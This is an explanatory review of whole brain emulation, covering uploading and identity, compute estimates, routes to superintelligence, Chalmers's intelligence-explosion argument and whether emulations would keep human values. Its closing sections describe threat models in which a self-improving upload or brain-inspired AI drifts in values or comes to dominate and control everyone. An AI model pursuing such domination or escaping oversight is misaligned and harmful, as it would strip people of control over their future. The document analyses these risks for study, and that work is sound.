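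The comparison with a play has a weakness, because the text of a play can stay the same for centuries, while a person changes every day. After a year, BioDave and DigiDave will have different memories and perhaps different opinions. If they still belong to one type, Walker needs a rule for how much they can differ. If they don't, it is unclear why Dave would still belong to his original type after an ordinary year without uploading.

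### Can you fax a person?

In *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater, 2021), the philosopher Jonah Goldwater argues that uploading works like faxing. As a child, he could not understand why a sheet of paper was still in his father's fax machine after it had been sent. The sheet stays because the machine sends only instructions for marking another one. On this view, you can be uploaded if you are like the message, but not if you are like the paper. If you are like the message, you can also be sent to a thousand machines at once.

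Goldwater compares a novel with a painting. A novel survives if its manuscript burns after publication, but a painting is lost if its canvas burns, however good the photographs of it are. He argues that the main theories of identity, including those based on memory, treat people like paintings. When John Locke imagined a prince's soul carrying its memories into a cobbler's body, the soul itself moved and was not copied. Anyone who expects to survive uploading must therefore think that people are abstract objects, as novels are.

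Olson objects that people do things and abstract objects can't. Goldwater, who takes no side on whether people are abstract, thinks someone who believes they are could answer this. Someone who thinks she is an immaterial soul can still say "I run fast", meaning that her body does. Parfit's followers can avoid the choice altogether, since the fax argument is a problem only for people who need the upload to be Dave.

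Goldwater also criticises the argument from gradual replacement. Replacing the fibres of a letter one by one would not send a fax of it to anyone. Similarly, a patient whose neurons are gradually replaced with silicon is a cyborg who has stayed in one place, so surviving that procedure is no reason to expect to survive a scan. He notes that Massimo Pigliucci made a similar criticism in 2014. In 2012, Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider objected that, however slowly uploading goes, there must be a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and a new mind begins. Chalmers replied that they had misunderstood gradual uploading, in which the brain goes from 100% biological to 99% and so on, with no such moment.

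These criticisms work better against scanning than against gradual replacement, but one version of gradual replacement makes the two harder to tell apart. Chalmers suggests that the replacement devices could send their processing to a computer by radio. All of Dave's thinking would then end up outside his skull, even though nobody ever copied him and started the copy up. Goldwater's claim that replacing parts sends nothing beyond the body is false in this case.

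### Does speed matter?

Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argued in 2016 that nobody can consistently accept gradual replacement of neurons and reject scanning. Replacing a whole brain at 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days. If the process were sped up little by little, it would eventually become instant replacement, with no point where death could plausibly begin. They add that instant replacement differs from scanning a brain and rebuilding it elsewhere only in how far the new neurons are from the old ones.

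Weber (2025), in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that whether an ordinary object survives having its parts replaced depends on the speed of replacement. If a garage replaces your car's parts over many years, you still have your old car, but if it throws them all away at once and builds the same model from new parts, you have a new car. He explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier state produces its later state. A new part has to work alongside the old ones for a while before it belongs to the object and can help it persist.

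He illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which each added part stays new for three units of time and then becomes old. The table shows how much of the object's next state comes from old parts.

| Parts replaced per unit of time | Share of the next state caused by old parts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 70% |
| All 100 at once | 0% |

Weber concludes that a person could survive gradual replacement but not a scan, provided that survival requires the same continuing "mental hardware". He considers this the standard view among philosophers who think identity is psychological. Some who think it is biological could agree with him about gradual replacement, since an animal might survive having its brain replaced.

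His account depends on how long a silicon neuron takes to become part of a brain, which nobody knows how to measure. Suppose a surgeon replaced all 86 billion neurons in an hour. If each new neuron needed a day to become an old part, every one would still be new at the end, and the patient would presumably be dead. If each needed a second, about 99.97% of the brain would consist of old parts at any moment, and the patient would survive. Weber accepts that in borderline cases it may be indeterminate whether someone has survived. He thinks we find this hard to believe because we imagine our own future from the inside and can't picture half having an experience.

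If Weber is right, the people most likely to be uploaded first will not survive it. Destructive scanning looks far more achievable than gradually replacing living neurons. Gradual replacement also needs a working brain, so it can't be used for anyone whose brain has already been chemically fixed and stored.

### Is it worth the risk?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that uploading is imprudent even for someone who thinks it would probably work. His argument resembles Pascal's wager. If uploading works, a healthy person who declines misses some benefits, but by then medicine may offer a very long life anyway. If it doesn't work, a person who accepts dies. Agar mainly worries that the upload would have no mind, but the reasoning also applies if it would be a different person.

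The strength of this argument depends on what the person has to lose. Let p be the chance of surviving the upload, U the value of life afterwards, and B the value of the life the person would otherwise have. Purely for the person's own sake, uploading is worth it only if p × U is greater than B. Suppose that p is 10% and every year of life is equally valuable. Someone with 50 good years left should upload only if survival would give them more than 500 years, while someone with a month left would need just over ten months. If a person has already died and left a preserved brain, B is zero, and any chance of a good life is a gain. The essay *killed by bad philosophy* describes our grandchildren wondering why we refused brain preservation and uploading when both could have saved us. By this calculation, its case is stronger for the dying than for the healthy.

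More philosophers regard uploading as death than as survival. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 1,017 respondents answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards calling it death and 27.5% survival. Respondents were more evenly divided about a teletransporter that rebuilds the body from new matter, which 40.1% called death and 35.2% survival. Doubts about whether a computer can be conscious probably account for part of the gap, since the teletransporter produces a living brain. The uploading question did not specify whether the replacement was gradual, so the result is little help in judging Weber's view.

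People's answers depend heavily on their theory of identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67% of those who favoured a psychological view thought they would survive the teletransporter, compared with 12% of those who favoured a biological one.

### What the copy would inherit

An accurate emulation of Dave would have his memories and character whether or not Dave had survived. Wang (2026) argues that if an upload were conscious, its consciousness would belong to "it" and no longer to "me". Even if this is right, the upload would still love Dave's children and resent his enemies.

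Society would have to decide what a copy inherits from the original, including responsibility for crimes. Walker imagines a law that treats every replica as a new person. Under that law, a murderer who believed he would survive copying could kill his rival, destroy his own body in the copying machine, and escape punishment because his copy would legally be someone else. Walker takes this as a practical reason for the law to base identity on psychological continuity, even if philosophers never agree about identity.

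In everyday life, people may judge whether an upload is still the same person mainly by its moral character. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked 148 Americans about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident in 2049. Each participant read about one outcome of the operation and rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

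| What Jim lost | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| His memories of life before the accident | 3.7 |
| All his desires | 3.7 |
| His moral conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of conscience moved the average past the neutral point of 4. In another experiment, 209 people rated how much a pill would change someone if it altered a single trait. Moral traits averaged 61%, personality 52% and memories 39%. Losing cherished memories of time with parents scored 53%, while losing memories of commuting scored 22%, less than curing short-sightedness. The pattern also held in two experiments about souls and reincarnation. *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* (Feldman and Wong, 2025) reports a successful replication.

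These experiments don't show who would survive uploading. A widow who says her husband "came back from the war a different man" doesn't mean he died there, and participants who rated change as a percentage may also have been thinking of similarity rather than survival. They were also judging other people, and Strohminger and Nichols suggest that memory may matter more when we think about ourselves. The results are a better guide to how an upload's family and friends would react. They might forgive gaps in its memory but feel they had lost the person they knew if it remembered everything and no longer cared about anyone.

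They might react similarly to later upgrades. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of their mind if it happened gradually, with enough psychological continuity at each stage. In the last experiment, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how far various changes would alter his "true self". Becoming better at planning scored 39%, becoming generous 61% and becoming cruel 71%, so even an upload that had improved morally might seem like someone else.

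## How could emulations become superintelligent?

An accurate emulation of a physicist would be about as good at physics as the physicist. To do better, it would have to run faster, be copied many times or become smarter. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes three kinds of superintelligence that roughly match these routes. A *speed* superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but far faster. A *collective* superintelligence, introduced earlier, is made up of many smaller minds. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, perhaps by as much as we are smarter than chimpanzees. Bostrom thinks that any of the three could eventually build the other two.

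### Running faster

An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a human mind would experience a century in about five weeks. It could do a lifetime's work in mathematics or programming while its human colleagues finished one project. But the rest of the world would seem very slow to it. If a person took ten seconds to answer a question, the emulation would wait nearly three hours, and a three-day laboratory experiment would take eight years of its time. Extra speed therefore helps most with work that needs only thought and computing.

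Early emulations would be much slower than this. At the usual 10,000 updates per simulated second, a computer has 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) to finish each update at human speed, and 10 microseconds at ten times human speed. If the emulation ran on 20,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, each chip would hold about 4.3 million neurons and need roughly 11 microseconds to update them, not counting the time needed to process synapses and send spikes to other chips. That rules out ten times human speed, and five times looks more realistic.

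Adding chips would speed up the calculation, but the chips would have to pass more signals to each other. At a thousand times human speed, each step would last a tenth of a microsecond, and light travels only 30 metres in that time. The chips could exchange spikes less often than every step, because signals in a real brain also take time to arrive. Even so, a thousandfold speed-up would probably need a simpler brain model or a new kind of computer, with memory and processing much closer together.

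### Copying an expert

A hospital that wants a thousand more surgeons has to wait more than a decade while a thousand people train. With emulations, it could train one surgeon and make copies, each of which would start work with all of the original's skills and memories. Sending one emulation, about 2 petabytes of data, over a single fast data-centre link would take around 11 hours.

A thousand copies of one expert would be less useful than a thousand different experts, because the copies would start with the same blind spots and tend to get stuck on a problem in the same place. Someone assembling a team would do better to copy several people who think differently.

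Copying also does little to speed up work that has to happen in order. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that each depend on the one before, a thousand copies can finish the project at most 9.9 times faster than one, and even a million copies would be less than ten times faster. A mind that ran a hundred times faster would speed up the sequential steps too.

### How many could run today?

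The number of emulations that the world's computers could run depends mainly on memory. With the event-driven programs described earlier, chips can do the calculations fast enough, but they must still store data for every synapse. The computing estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues assume 170 trillion synapses. Storing the data these synapses need for long-term learning takes about 5 petabytes, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory.

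Engineers could reduce the hardware each emulation needs by storing numbers less precisely and deleting the weakest synapses. The usual central estimate of about 20,000 chips per emulation assumes they do both.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 12 million H100s by mid-2025 and 20 million by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026), capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. The last column uses about 31 million for mid-2026, which is the mid-2025 figure multiplied by 2.6.

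| How the synapses are stored | Memory | H100s per emulation | Emulations the world could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, at full precision | 5 petabytes | 60,000 | 500 |
| All of them, at lower precision | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | 800 |
| Lower precision, weakest half deleted | 1.75 petabytes | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Lower precision, weakest three-quarters deleted | 0.9 petabytes | 10,000 | 3,100 |

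The last two rows are doubtful. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly after losing half its synapses, and weak synapses may hold some of what makes one person's memories different from another's. The first two rows are a safer basis for planning a faithful upload.

The chip count is uncertain too. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, an "H100-equivalent" measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, so it is only a rough guide to memory. The count also includes chips not yet installed. Building more chips may be harder for emulation than for other uses, since fast memory was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

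1,600 emulations running at five times human speed would do only as much thinking as 8,000 people. Many companies employ more people than that, and Bostrom does not count companies as superintelligent. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, each emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run, or $8,000 for each hour of human-speed thought.

These figures describe today's chips, and even Schons does not expect a human emulation before the late 2040s. *Compute Forecast*, from the AI forecasting project AI 2027, projects 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for about 5,000 emulations at 20,000 chips each. If capacity grew 2.6-fold every year from mid-2026 to mid-2031, there would be enough for around 180,000, though few industries sustain such growth for long. Collective superintelligence through copying therefore looks possible eventually, but it would not arrive with the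 first emulations.

### Editing, enlarging and joining minds

Human minds may be unable to solve some problems no matter how long they work on them, just as a million chimpanzees would not discover calculus. Solving those problems would take better minds, and there are roughly three ways to make an emulation smarter.

The simplest way to make an emulation more intelligent is to edit it. Drugs already change attention and mood by altering how neurons respond to chemical signals. In an emulation, an engineer could make such a change in one small region, which no pill can do, and restore a backup if it went badly. She could also make a hundred copies, change each one differently and keep whichever did best on a test. Damaging some of the copies would be a moral problem, and the method would be expensive because a hundred emulations would occupy 2 million chips.

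Another option is to enlarge the brain, which no longer has to fit inside a skull. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' and have mostly the same kinds of parts, so adding more neurons might help a great deal. But a child's brain learns to use its neurons as it grows, whereas neurons added to an adult emulation would have no useful connections at first. The emulation might need years of subjective time to benefit from them.

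Minds could also join together. Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola's *Coalescing Minds* (2012) describes this as a split-brain operation in reverse. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of fibres that links the brain's two halves. In some experiments after this surgery, each half seems to have perceptions that the other lacks. If the surgery can partly divide a mind, connecting two brains might partly unite two minds.

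Sotala and Valpola propose doing this through an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that exchanges signals with it the way the brain's own regions do with each other. They argue that the brain could learn to use one because the cortex, its folded outer layer, seems to process all kinds of information in much the same way. A limited link might let two people share memories, and a much denser one might merge them into a single mind.

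Emulations could form such links without surgery, but they would still have to learn how each other's brains represent information. The pattern of activity that represents a grandmother in one brain has no meaning in another. The two halves of a brain have exchanged signals since before birth, but two adult emulations would be starting without that history. A joined mind might therefore take a long time to outperform two people having a conversation.

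### Chalmers's argument for an explosion

Each of these methods might produce one improvement, but the case for superintelligence is much stronger if each improvement makes the next one easier. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than us at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could design one better than itself. Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) turned this into a formal argument that does not depend on intelligence being a single thing.

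His argument needs two abilities. The first, G, is an ability that helps its owner create systems with more of the same ability. Programming skill is a possible example. The second, H, is something we care about for other reasons, such as the ability to do science. Let G(x) be how much of G a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G that x could give to a system it created. The argument then has two premises:

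1. G is self-amplifying, starting from us. This means that we can create a system with more G than we have, and that among the systems descended from us, any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′.
2. A high enough level of G always brings any given level of H.

The conclusion is that, unless there is a "defeater", there will be systems with far more of both G and H than any human has. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to create them.

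To see why the conclusion follows, suppose we create a system whose G is δ times ours, where δ is greater than 1. Its G′ is then at least δ times ours as well. Since we could create a system at level δ, it can create one at level δ², which can create one at δ³, and after n generations the level is at least δⁿ times ours. By the second premise, H then rises too.

If each generation improves by 10%, δ is 1.1. A hundredfold rise takes log(100)/log(1.1) ≈ 48.3 generations, so the 49th generation is the first to exceed it. If a large rise in H required a thousandfold rise in G, it would take 73 generations. The premises need to hold only for the required number of generations, and only for one type of system.

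This argument has no timeline. If every generation took two years, 49 of them would take 98 years. But if each generation also thought twice as fast as the one before, the second would take one year, the third six months, and so on, so all 49 would take just under four years. Physical limits would stop the doubling long before the 49th generation, since 48 doublings multiply speed by nearly 300 trillion. A much smaller speed-up could still shorten the process by decades.

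Hanson objected that the conclusion is unsurprising because human intelligence is already rising, with average IQ scores going up by about three points a decade. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers that this would add only 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people smarter than anyone alive today, but he reserves "superintelligence" for minds as far above the smartest human as that human is above a mouse.

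### What could stop it?

Chalmers groups the obstacles into three kinds. *Structural* obstacles prevent G from amplifying itself. Humans might already be close to the highest possible intelligence, which he finds unlikely because evolution would have had to reach the limit just recently. We might also be unable to create anything smarter than ourselves. He thinks the most serious structural obstacle is diminishing returns. Suppose the first improvement is 10% and each later one is half the size of the one before:

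| Generation | Level of G if every gain is 10% | Level of G if gains halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 106.7 | 1.21 |

In the right-hand column, G never rises more than about 21% above its starting level, however many generations follow. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised the argument on these grounds. Chalmers replied that his premises rule out shrinking gains, so the argument is valid. He is right, but whether the first premise is true remains in dispute.

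Chalmers offers only weak evidence for this claim. He notes that Alan Turing was not vastly smarter than an average person, yet Turing helped to design the computer while most people design nothing of importance. This suggests that a small difference in ability can make a large difference in results. It doesn't show that the results would keep growing over dozens of rounds, as the easiest improvements are used up. The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage gains become equal steps, so the explosion becomes a straight line. Chalmers accepts this and says the argument is interesting only if the scale fits what people ordinarily mean by much greater intelligence.

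*Correlation* obstacles are reasons that G can increase without H increasing. For example, a series of ever better programmers might be no wiser than the first, and no better at making peace. Chalmers suggests that a brilliant designer could at least build *other* systems with the missing ability. This works better for abilities that someone can test. A designer can check whether a new mind proves theorems, but may not be able to recognise a mind that is wiser than her own.

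*Manifestation* obstacles are the defeaters. Disasters or energy shortages could stop progress, but Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is more likely to do so. People might ban the research, or each generation might decide that creating a smarter successor was against its interests. When he discussed this at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the government would not stop such work, for fear that a foreign power would get there first.

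Emulations would bring human motives to that decision. Someone who remembers a human life might refuse to let engineers rebuild her mind, or object to a successor that could take her job. However, one willing volunteer is enough to start the process. Chalmers adds that an intelligence explosion may be inevitable if the first mind above human level strongly wants to create greater ones. If a later mind is the first to want this, others might be able to stop it.

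### Would anyone know what to improve?

Chalmers recognises a further problem with emulation. He calls a way of making minds "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce smarter minds, as when a better learning algorithm yields a smarter program. Emulation isn't clearly extendible, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy smarter. He compares it to ordinary reproduction, where better sex does not produce cleverer babies. He also does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. A faster emulation could look for the first real improvement sooner, but somebody would still have to find it.

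The main attraction of emulation is that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. But they could then end up with a working mind and no idea how to make it smarter. The engineer Igor Aleksander argued that nobody could design a mind above human level without a complete theory of how human minds work. Chalmers replied that the understanding could come afterwards, from experiments on the emulation.

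Researchers could record every spike in an emulation, which they can't yet do in any animal. They could also reset the emulation to the same moment a thousand times, changing one synapse each time to see the effect. This would remove most of the obstacles to learning how a living brain works, although each rerun would raise the moral questions discussed earlier.

But knowing how a brain works does not make it easy to change. Good programmers divide software into parts so that they can alter one without breaking the others. Brains did not evolve to be modified this way, and many brain chemicals do several jobs. Benzodiazepine drugs, for example, relieve anxiety but also impair the formation of new memories. If such a small chemical change has unwanted effects, making someone much smarter will probably have more.

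The human brain might also be a local maximum, meaning that every small change would make it worse even though some very different designs would be better. Chalmers doubts this, because there are so many ways to change a mind that at least one of them probably improves it. He adds that designers can also switch directly to a very different design that they have reason to think is good. An emulation changed in this way would lose much of its human design, so there would be much less reason to expect it to behave like a human.

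Testing would slow every generation down. A change that improved someone's test scores in a day might make them depressed or reckless within a year. At five times human speed, watching an emulation for one subjective year takes 73 days, so 49 generations would take almost ten years even if engineers found each improvement instantly. Skipping the long tests would save time, but the project would know much less about the minds it was making.

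### Brain-inspired AI

The research needed for uploading could also lead to superintelligence without uploading anyone. Once scientists had worked out the update rules, an AI developer could put them into a new system and train it from scratch. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that a push towards emulation might first produce this kind of brain-inspired AI, which he considers potentially more dangerous than either an emulation or an AI built on principles its makers understand.

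A brain-inspired AI would be much easier to build than an upload. Its makers would not need to find 170 trillion synapses or reproduce one person's character, and they could leave out any part of the brain that did not help. They could also improve it by changing the learning rule or the training, which are methods that Chalmers calls extendible. It might have none of the attachments or moral habits that an emulation would inherit from the original person.

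Neuroscience has not contributed much to recent AI, which counts against this scenario. Artificial neural networks began as rough imitations of the brain, and research on vision influenced later image-recognition networks. But the standard method of training networks and the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, came mostly from mathematics and engineering. The brain's update rules could be an exception, because people learn from far less text than chatbots do. A developer who understood those rules might be able to build an AI that does the same.

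If AI becomes superintelligent before emulations do, emulations would not have to improve themselves. The AI could work out which changes to a brain are safe and design better hardware to run it. But emulations would then face much stronger competition from AI than from other emulations, since the 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a large language model that needs 8 to 16 chips per copy.

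## What would a new emulation value?

An accurate emulation would probably wake up wanting whatever the original person wanted. If a surgeon loves her daughter, takes pride in her work and resents her brother, something in her brain makes her do so. A good enough scan would capture it, even if nobody knew where it was or how it worked. The argument goes:

1. What a person values depends on the state of their brain and the rules by which that state changes.
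2. An accurate emulation starts in the same state and follows the same rules.
3. So an accurate emulation starts with the same values.

If "valuing" something means being disposed to choose it and work for it, an emulation can have values without being conscious or being the same person as the one who was scanned.

Copying would also spare engineers the difficult job of specifying a mind's goals. Anyone who designs a mind from scratch has to give it goals, by programming or training, and then check that it has the ones they intended. Engineers who copied a mind would still have to check that the copy was accurate.

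### Basic values and the rest

Chalmers gives a cautious version of this argument in *The Singularity*. He expects emulations and enhanced humans to have "the same basic values as their human sources", where "values" covers goals, desires and preferences of every kind. Less basic values could change with circumstances. For example, someone who values her own survival might care more about emulations once she is one. He expects larger differences if designers make several emulations of one person or adjust an emulation's values after starting it.

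He concludes only that such minds could lead to a world that broadly fits human values. They would inherit our faults, including desires we would rather not have, but he points out that we understand these faults well. He leaves open whether emulating humans would be morally better than creating a better species, and bases his case for emulation mainly on human self-interest.

The distinction between basic and non-basic values offers limited reassurance, because an emulation can keep all of its original's basic values and still behave in ways the original's friends would not expect. For example, a man whose basic loyalty is to "people like me" could turn against eight billion biological humans after uploading without changing any basic value.

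### Small chemical changes

The second step of the argument requires an accurate emulation, which takes more than a correct wiring map. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) count ion concentrations, receptor densities and the chemical tags on proteins as part of the brain's state. Drug experiments give some idea of how much this chemistry affects moral choices.

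In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or one 30-milligram dose of citalopram. This antidepressant strengthens the effect of serotonin, one of the brain's signalling chemicals. Each volunteer then made 172 choices that traded money for mildly painful electric shocks. The volunteer always kept the money, but the shocks sometimes went to an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and carried it out. The table shows how much money the average volunteer would give up to prevent one shock.

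| Who receives the shock | Placebo | Citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | 35p | 60p |
| A stranger | 44p | 73p |

The researchers modelled these choices with a number, κ (kappa), that measures how much a person minds causing pain. Leaving out an adjustment for losses, the value of an offer is:

value = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a penny. The offer breaks even when the money per shock equals κ/(1 − κ). If money is in pounds, 44p corresponds to a κ of about 0.31 and 73p to about 0.42. A single dose therefore had roughly the same effect as raising κ by a tenth of its range. The dose did not change how much pain the volunteers could stand.

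In a second experiment with 86 volunteers, levodopa had a weaker effect. This drug raises levels of dopamine, another signalling chemical. People on the placebo minded hurting a stranger more than hurting themselves, but people on levodopa showed no clear difference between the two. They chose to give the stranger about ten more shocks in total than the placebo group did.

An emulation that got serotonin slightly wrong might therefore be more or less willing to hurt people than the original. But these were modest changes in choices about pennies and mild shocks. Millions of people take similar antidepressants and their families still see them as the same people, so errors of this size would probably leave most of a person's values intact. However, an emulation's errors could be much larger and affect many chemicals at once.

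Some molecular differences hardly matter. The two common human versions of COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, differ by a single amino acid. Early studies linked them to differences in memory and flexible thinking, but pooled results from many studies showed effects close to zero on most mental tests. Modellers would have to find out which details they could safely ignore.

An emulation probably couldn't go without sleep and keep the same values. In 2022 Eti Ben Simon and colleagues reported that 24 volunteers were less willing to help other people after a night without sleep. The team also found that charitable donations in the United States fell by about 10% just after the clocks went forward, when people lose an hour of sleep. An emulation that never slept, or slept badly because of a modelling error, might become less generous.

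An emulation with a fault like some brain injuries could pass most of an ethics test, because such a fault can affect one kind of moral judgement and spare others. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eyes involved in emotion. The patients were unusually willing to approve of killing one person with their own hands to save several others, but they judged many other moral questions normally.

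Engineers would also have to make choices that no brain scan could settle. The glands that produce cortisol, testosterone and many other hormones are outside the skull. The engineers would have to model them, or at least decide how much of each hormone the emulated brain received, and that decision could affect the person's temper, fear and sexual desire.

### Starting right and learning wrongly

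An emulation could have the wrong values from the start, or it could start with the right ones and then learn from experience in the wrong way. Friends who knew the original well might notice the first fault within hours, but the second could take months to appear.

Adults whose prefrontal cortex is damaged often behave badly afterwards but can still explain the moral rules they are breaking. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two rare cases of young adults who had suffered such damage before they were 16 months old. They also behaved badly, but their moral reasoning was poor too, apparently because they had never learned the rules properly. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that the brain needs some of the same parts to acquire moral knowledge as to act on it.

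A simple model of learning shows why early tests could miss such a fault. Let V be how well an upload expects a certain kind of joke to go down. After each joke, V moves some fraction of the way towards what actually happened:

new V = V + a × (result − V)

Here a is the learning rate. Suppose V starts at 0, every joke hurts someone (a result of −1), and the upload stops joking once V falls below −0.5.

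| Learning rate | V after one joke | V after four jokes | People hurt before it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (the original person) | −0.20 | −0.59 | 4 |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.34 | 7 |
| 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.08 | 35 |

All three versions have the same memories and would answer every question identically before the first joke. The slowest learner does not want to hurt anyone, but it takes far too long to learn that it is doing so.

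Antidepressants seem able to alter learning in real people. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (2023), Langley, Armand and colleagues gave 66 volunteers either a placebo or escitalopram, a close relative of citalopram, for about 26 days. In two learning games, rewards had less influence on the choices of people taking the drug. Other tests, including those of memory and attention, found no reliable differences. Only 53% of the people on escitalopram guessed they were taking it, which suggests an upload might not notice a comparable change in itself.

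The size of the effect is very uncertain. In one game, the drug group's sensitivity to rewards was 2.77 points lower on the model's scale, but the plausible range ran from 0.40 to 5.29. The learning rates did not clearly differ, so the drug may have changed how strongly people acted on what they had learned. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (2025) gives more direct evidence about learning. In that trial of 64 volunteers, escitalopram reduced learning from punishment compared with a placebo. In *Dissociable effects of acute SSRI (escitalopram) on executive, learning and emotional functions* (2018), people given a single dose made an average of 4.55 errors while learning which of two options was usually rewarded, compared with 1.76 for people given a placebo.

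These games are relevant because people learn how to treat others partly from approval, anger and guilt, and an upload that responded wrongly to those signals could end up with different values. However, none of the games tested moral learning.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this kind of failure is likely. Its author expects early emulations to miss whole brain processes, which would cause "systematic compounding divergences" from the original. An upload might fail to form new concepts or feel no dread about things that ought to frighten it. The author also worries that researchers will use machine learning to fill the gaps in their knowledge. They could easily reward such a program for being useful, but would find it much harder to measure whether it learns as a human does. The resulting upload might seem perfectly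 human for 30 seconds and become steadily stranger over the following weeks.

### A human in a strange situation

Even a perfect emulation would wake up in circumstances no human has experienced. It would not age, and it might have no body, or a body that someone else could change. Its family might be dead, or might regard it as a machine.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on work with Carl Shulman, Salamon suggests that some of these changes could make emulations wiser. People who might live indefinitely have more future to lose, so they might plan further ahead and take fewer risks. Having lived through one enormous technological change, they might also take the dangers of the next one more seriously. But an upload with a recent backup has less to fear from an accident, and could become more reckless with itself and perhaps with others.

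Losing a body could weaken some kinds of sympathy. People know what it is like to be hungry, tired or ill, and this helps them care about others who are. An upload would remember these feelings at first, but after 50 years without hunger, famine might seem as remote as a medieval plague does to us. An emulated body with ordinary needs would help, although many uploads would probably ask to have the unpleasant feelings removed.

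Speed would isolate it too. To an upload running at five times human speed, a half-hour phone call with its daughter would last two and a half hours, and it would spend most of that time waiting for her to finish her sentences. Talking with other uploads would be much easier, and over the years the upload might come to care more about them than about biological humans.

### Who would be scanned?

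The first emulations would inherit the values of the people who were scanned, and those people would not be a random sample of humanity. If the scan destroys the brain, most volunteers will be people who are dying, people who died and had their brains preserved, or people who believe, unlike most philosophers, that they will survive the procedure.

Even a rare attitude could become common among uploads. Suppose that 10% of people would do almost anything to avoid death, and that they are 20 times as likely to volunteer as everyone else. Out of every 1,000 people, these 100 would supply as many volunteers as 2,000 of the others would, but there are only 900 others. The 100 would therefore make up 2,000/2,900, or 69%, of the volunteers.

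The law would affect who volunteered to be uploaded. *3. Uploading*, another LessWrong essay, points out that people who expected to become slaves or second-class citizens would presumably refuse, except perhaps to escape death. Secure rights would attract a wider range of people.

People emulated from preserved brains would bring old values with them. Someone who died in 2030 and woke in 2125, the median date in the neuroscientists' survey, would have opinions about sex, animals and nationality that were 95 years out of date. The effect would be like large numbers of people from 1931 joining today's electorate.

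Copying could narrow the range of values even further. Whoever owned the computers might fill them all with copies of one productive and agreeable employee. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, suggest that emulation may be safer if people scan brains before they fully understand them, because more emulations would exist at the start, though they consider this one of their weaker predictions. Presumably, scans would accumulate while researchers worked out how to run them, so many different people could be emulated at once if the owners of the scans chose to run them all.

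A project worried about safety could select volunteers for honesty and kindness. It would have a lifetime of evidence about each candidate, which is more than anyone has about a newly designed mind. But very little of that evidence would show how the candidate behaved with great power, because few people have ever had it.

### Would emulations be safer than designed AI?

Some people hope that emulations could become superintelligent before AI does, or at least supervise its development, because their motives would be easier to understand than an AI's. Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity". Governments could write laws for them in advance, since we already know a lot about what tempts and frightens people. Researchers could also test an emulation by restarting it repeatedly from the same moment in different situations, which is impossible with a human.

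She adds that a project ahead of its rivals could use emulations to gain time to think. The United States built the atomic bomb four years before any other country. With a similar lead, emulations running a thousand times faster than humans would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. But on the estimates given earlier, early emulations would run at about five times human speed, so they would have only 20 years. That could still help, but it would not fundamentally change the problem.

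Emulations would also have a human understanding of morality. Someone who asked an emulated nurse to keep a patient comfortable would not have to explain that killing the patient doesn't count. This was a bigger advantage when Salamon spoke than it is now, because language models trained on human writing also understand such instructions. But an emulation might also have the nurse's concern for the patient, which could still be an advantage.

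Critics reply that humans are a poor choice to hold great power. *3. Uploading* argues that having human desires is very different from wanting other people to get what they desire. Stalin had human values, and he killed millions of people. Ordinary people can't always be trusted either, which is why we have locks and police. The paper argues that an upload that made itself far more intelligent could dominate everyone else, including other uploads, and that even a very moral person might become a controlling autocrat. Virtual luxury wouldn't satisfy such a person, because dictators want admiration and obedience, and they seldom retire once they live in luxury.

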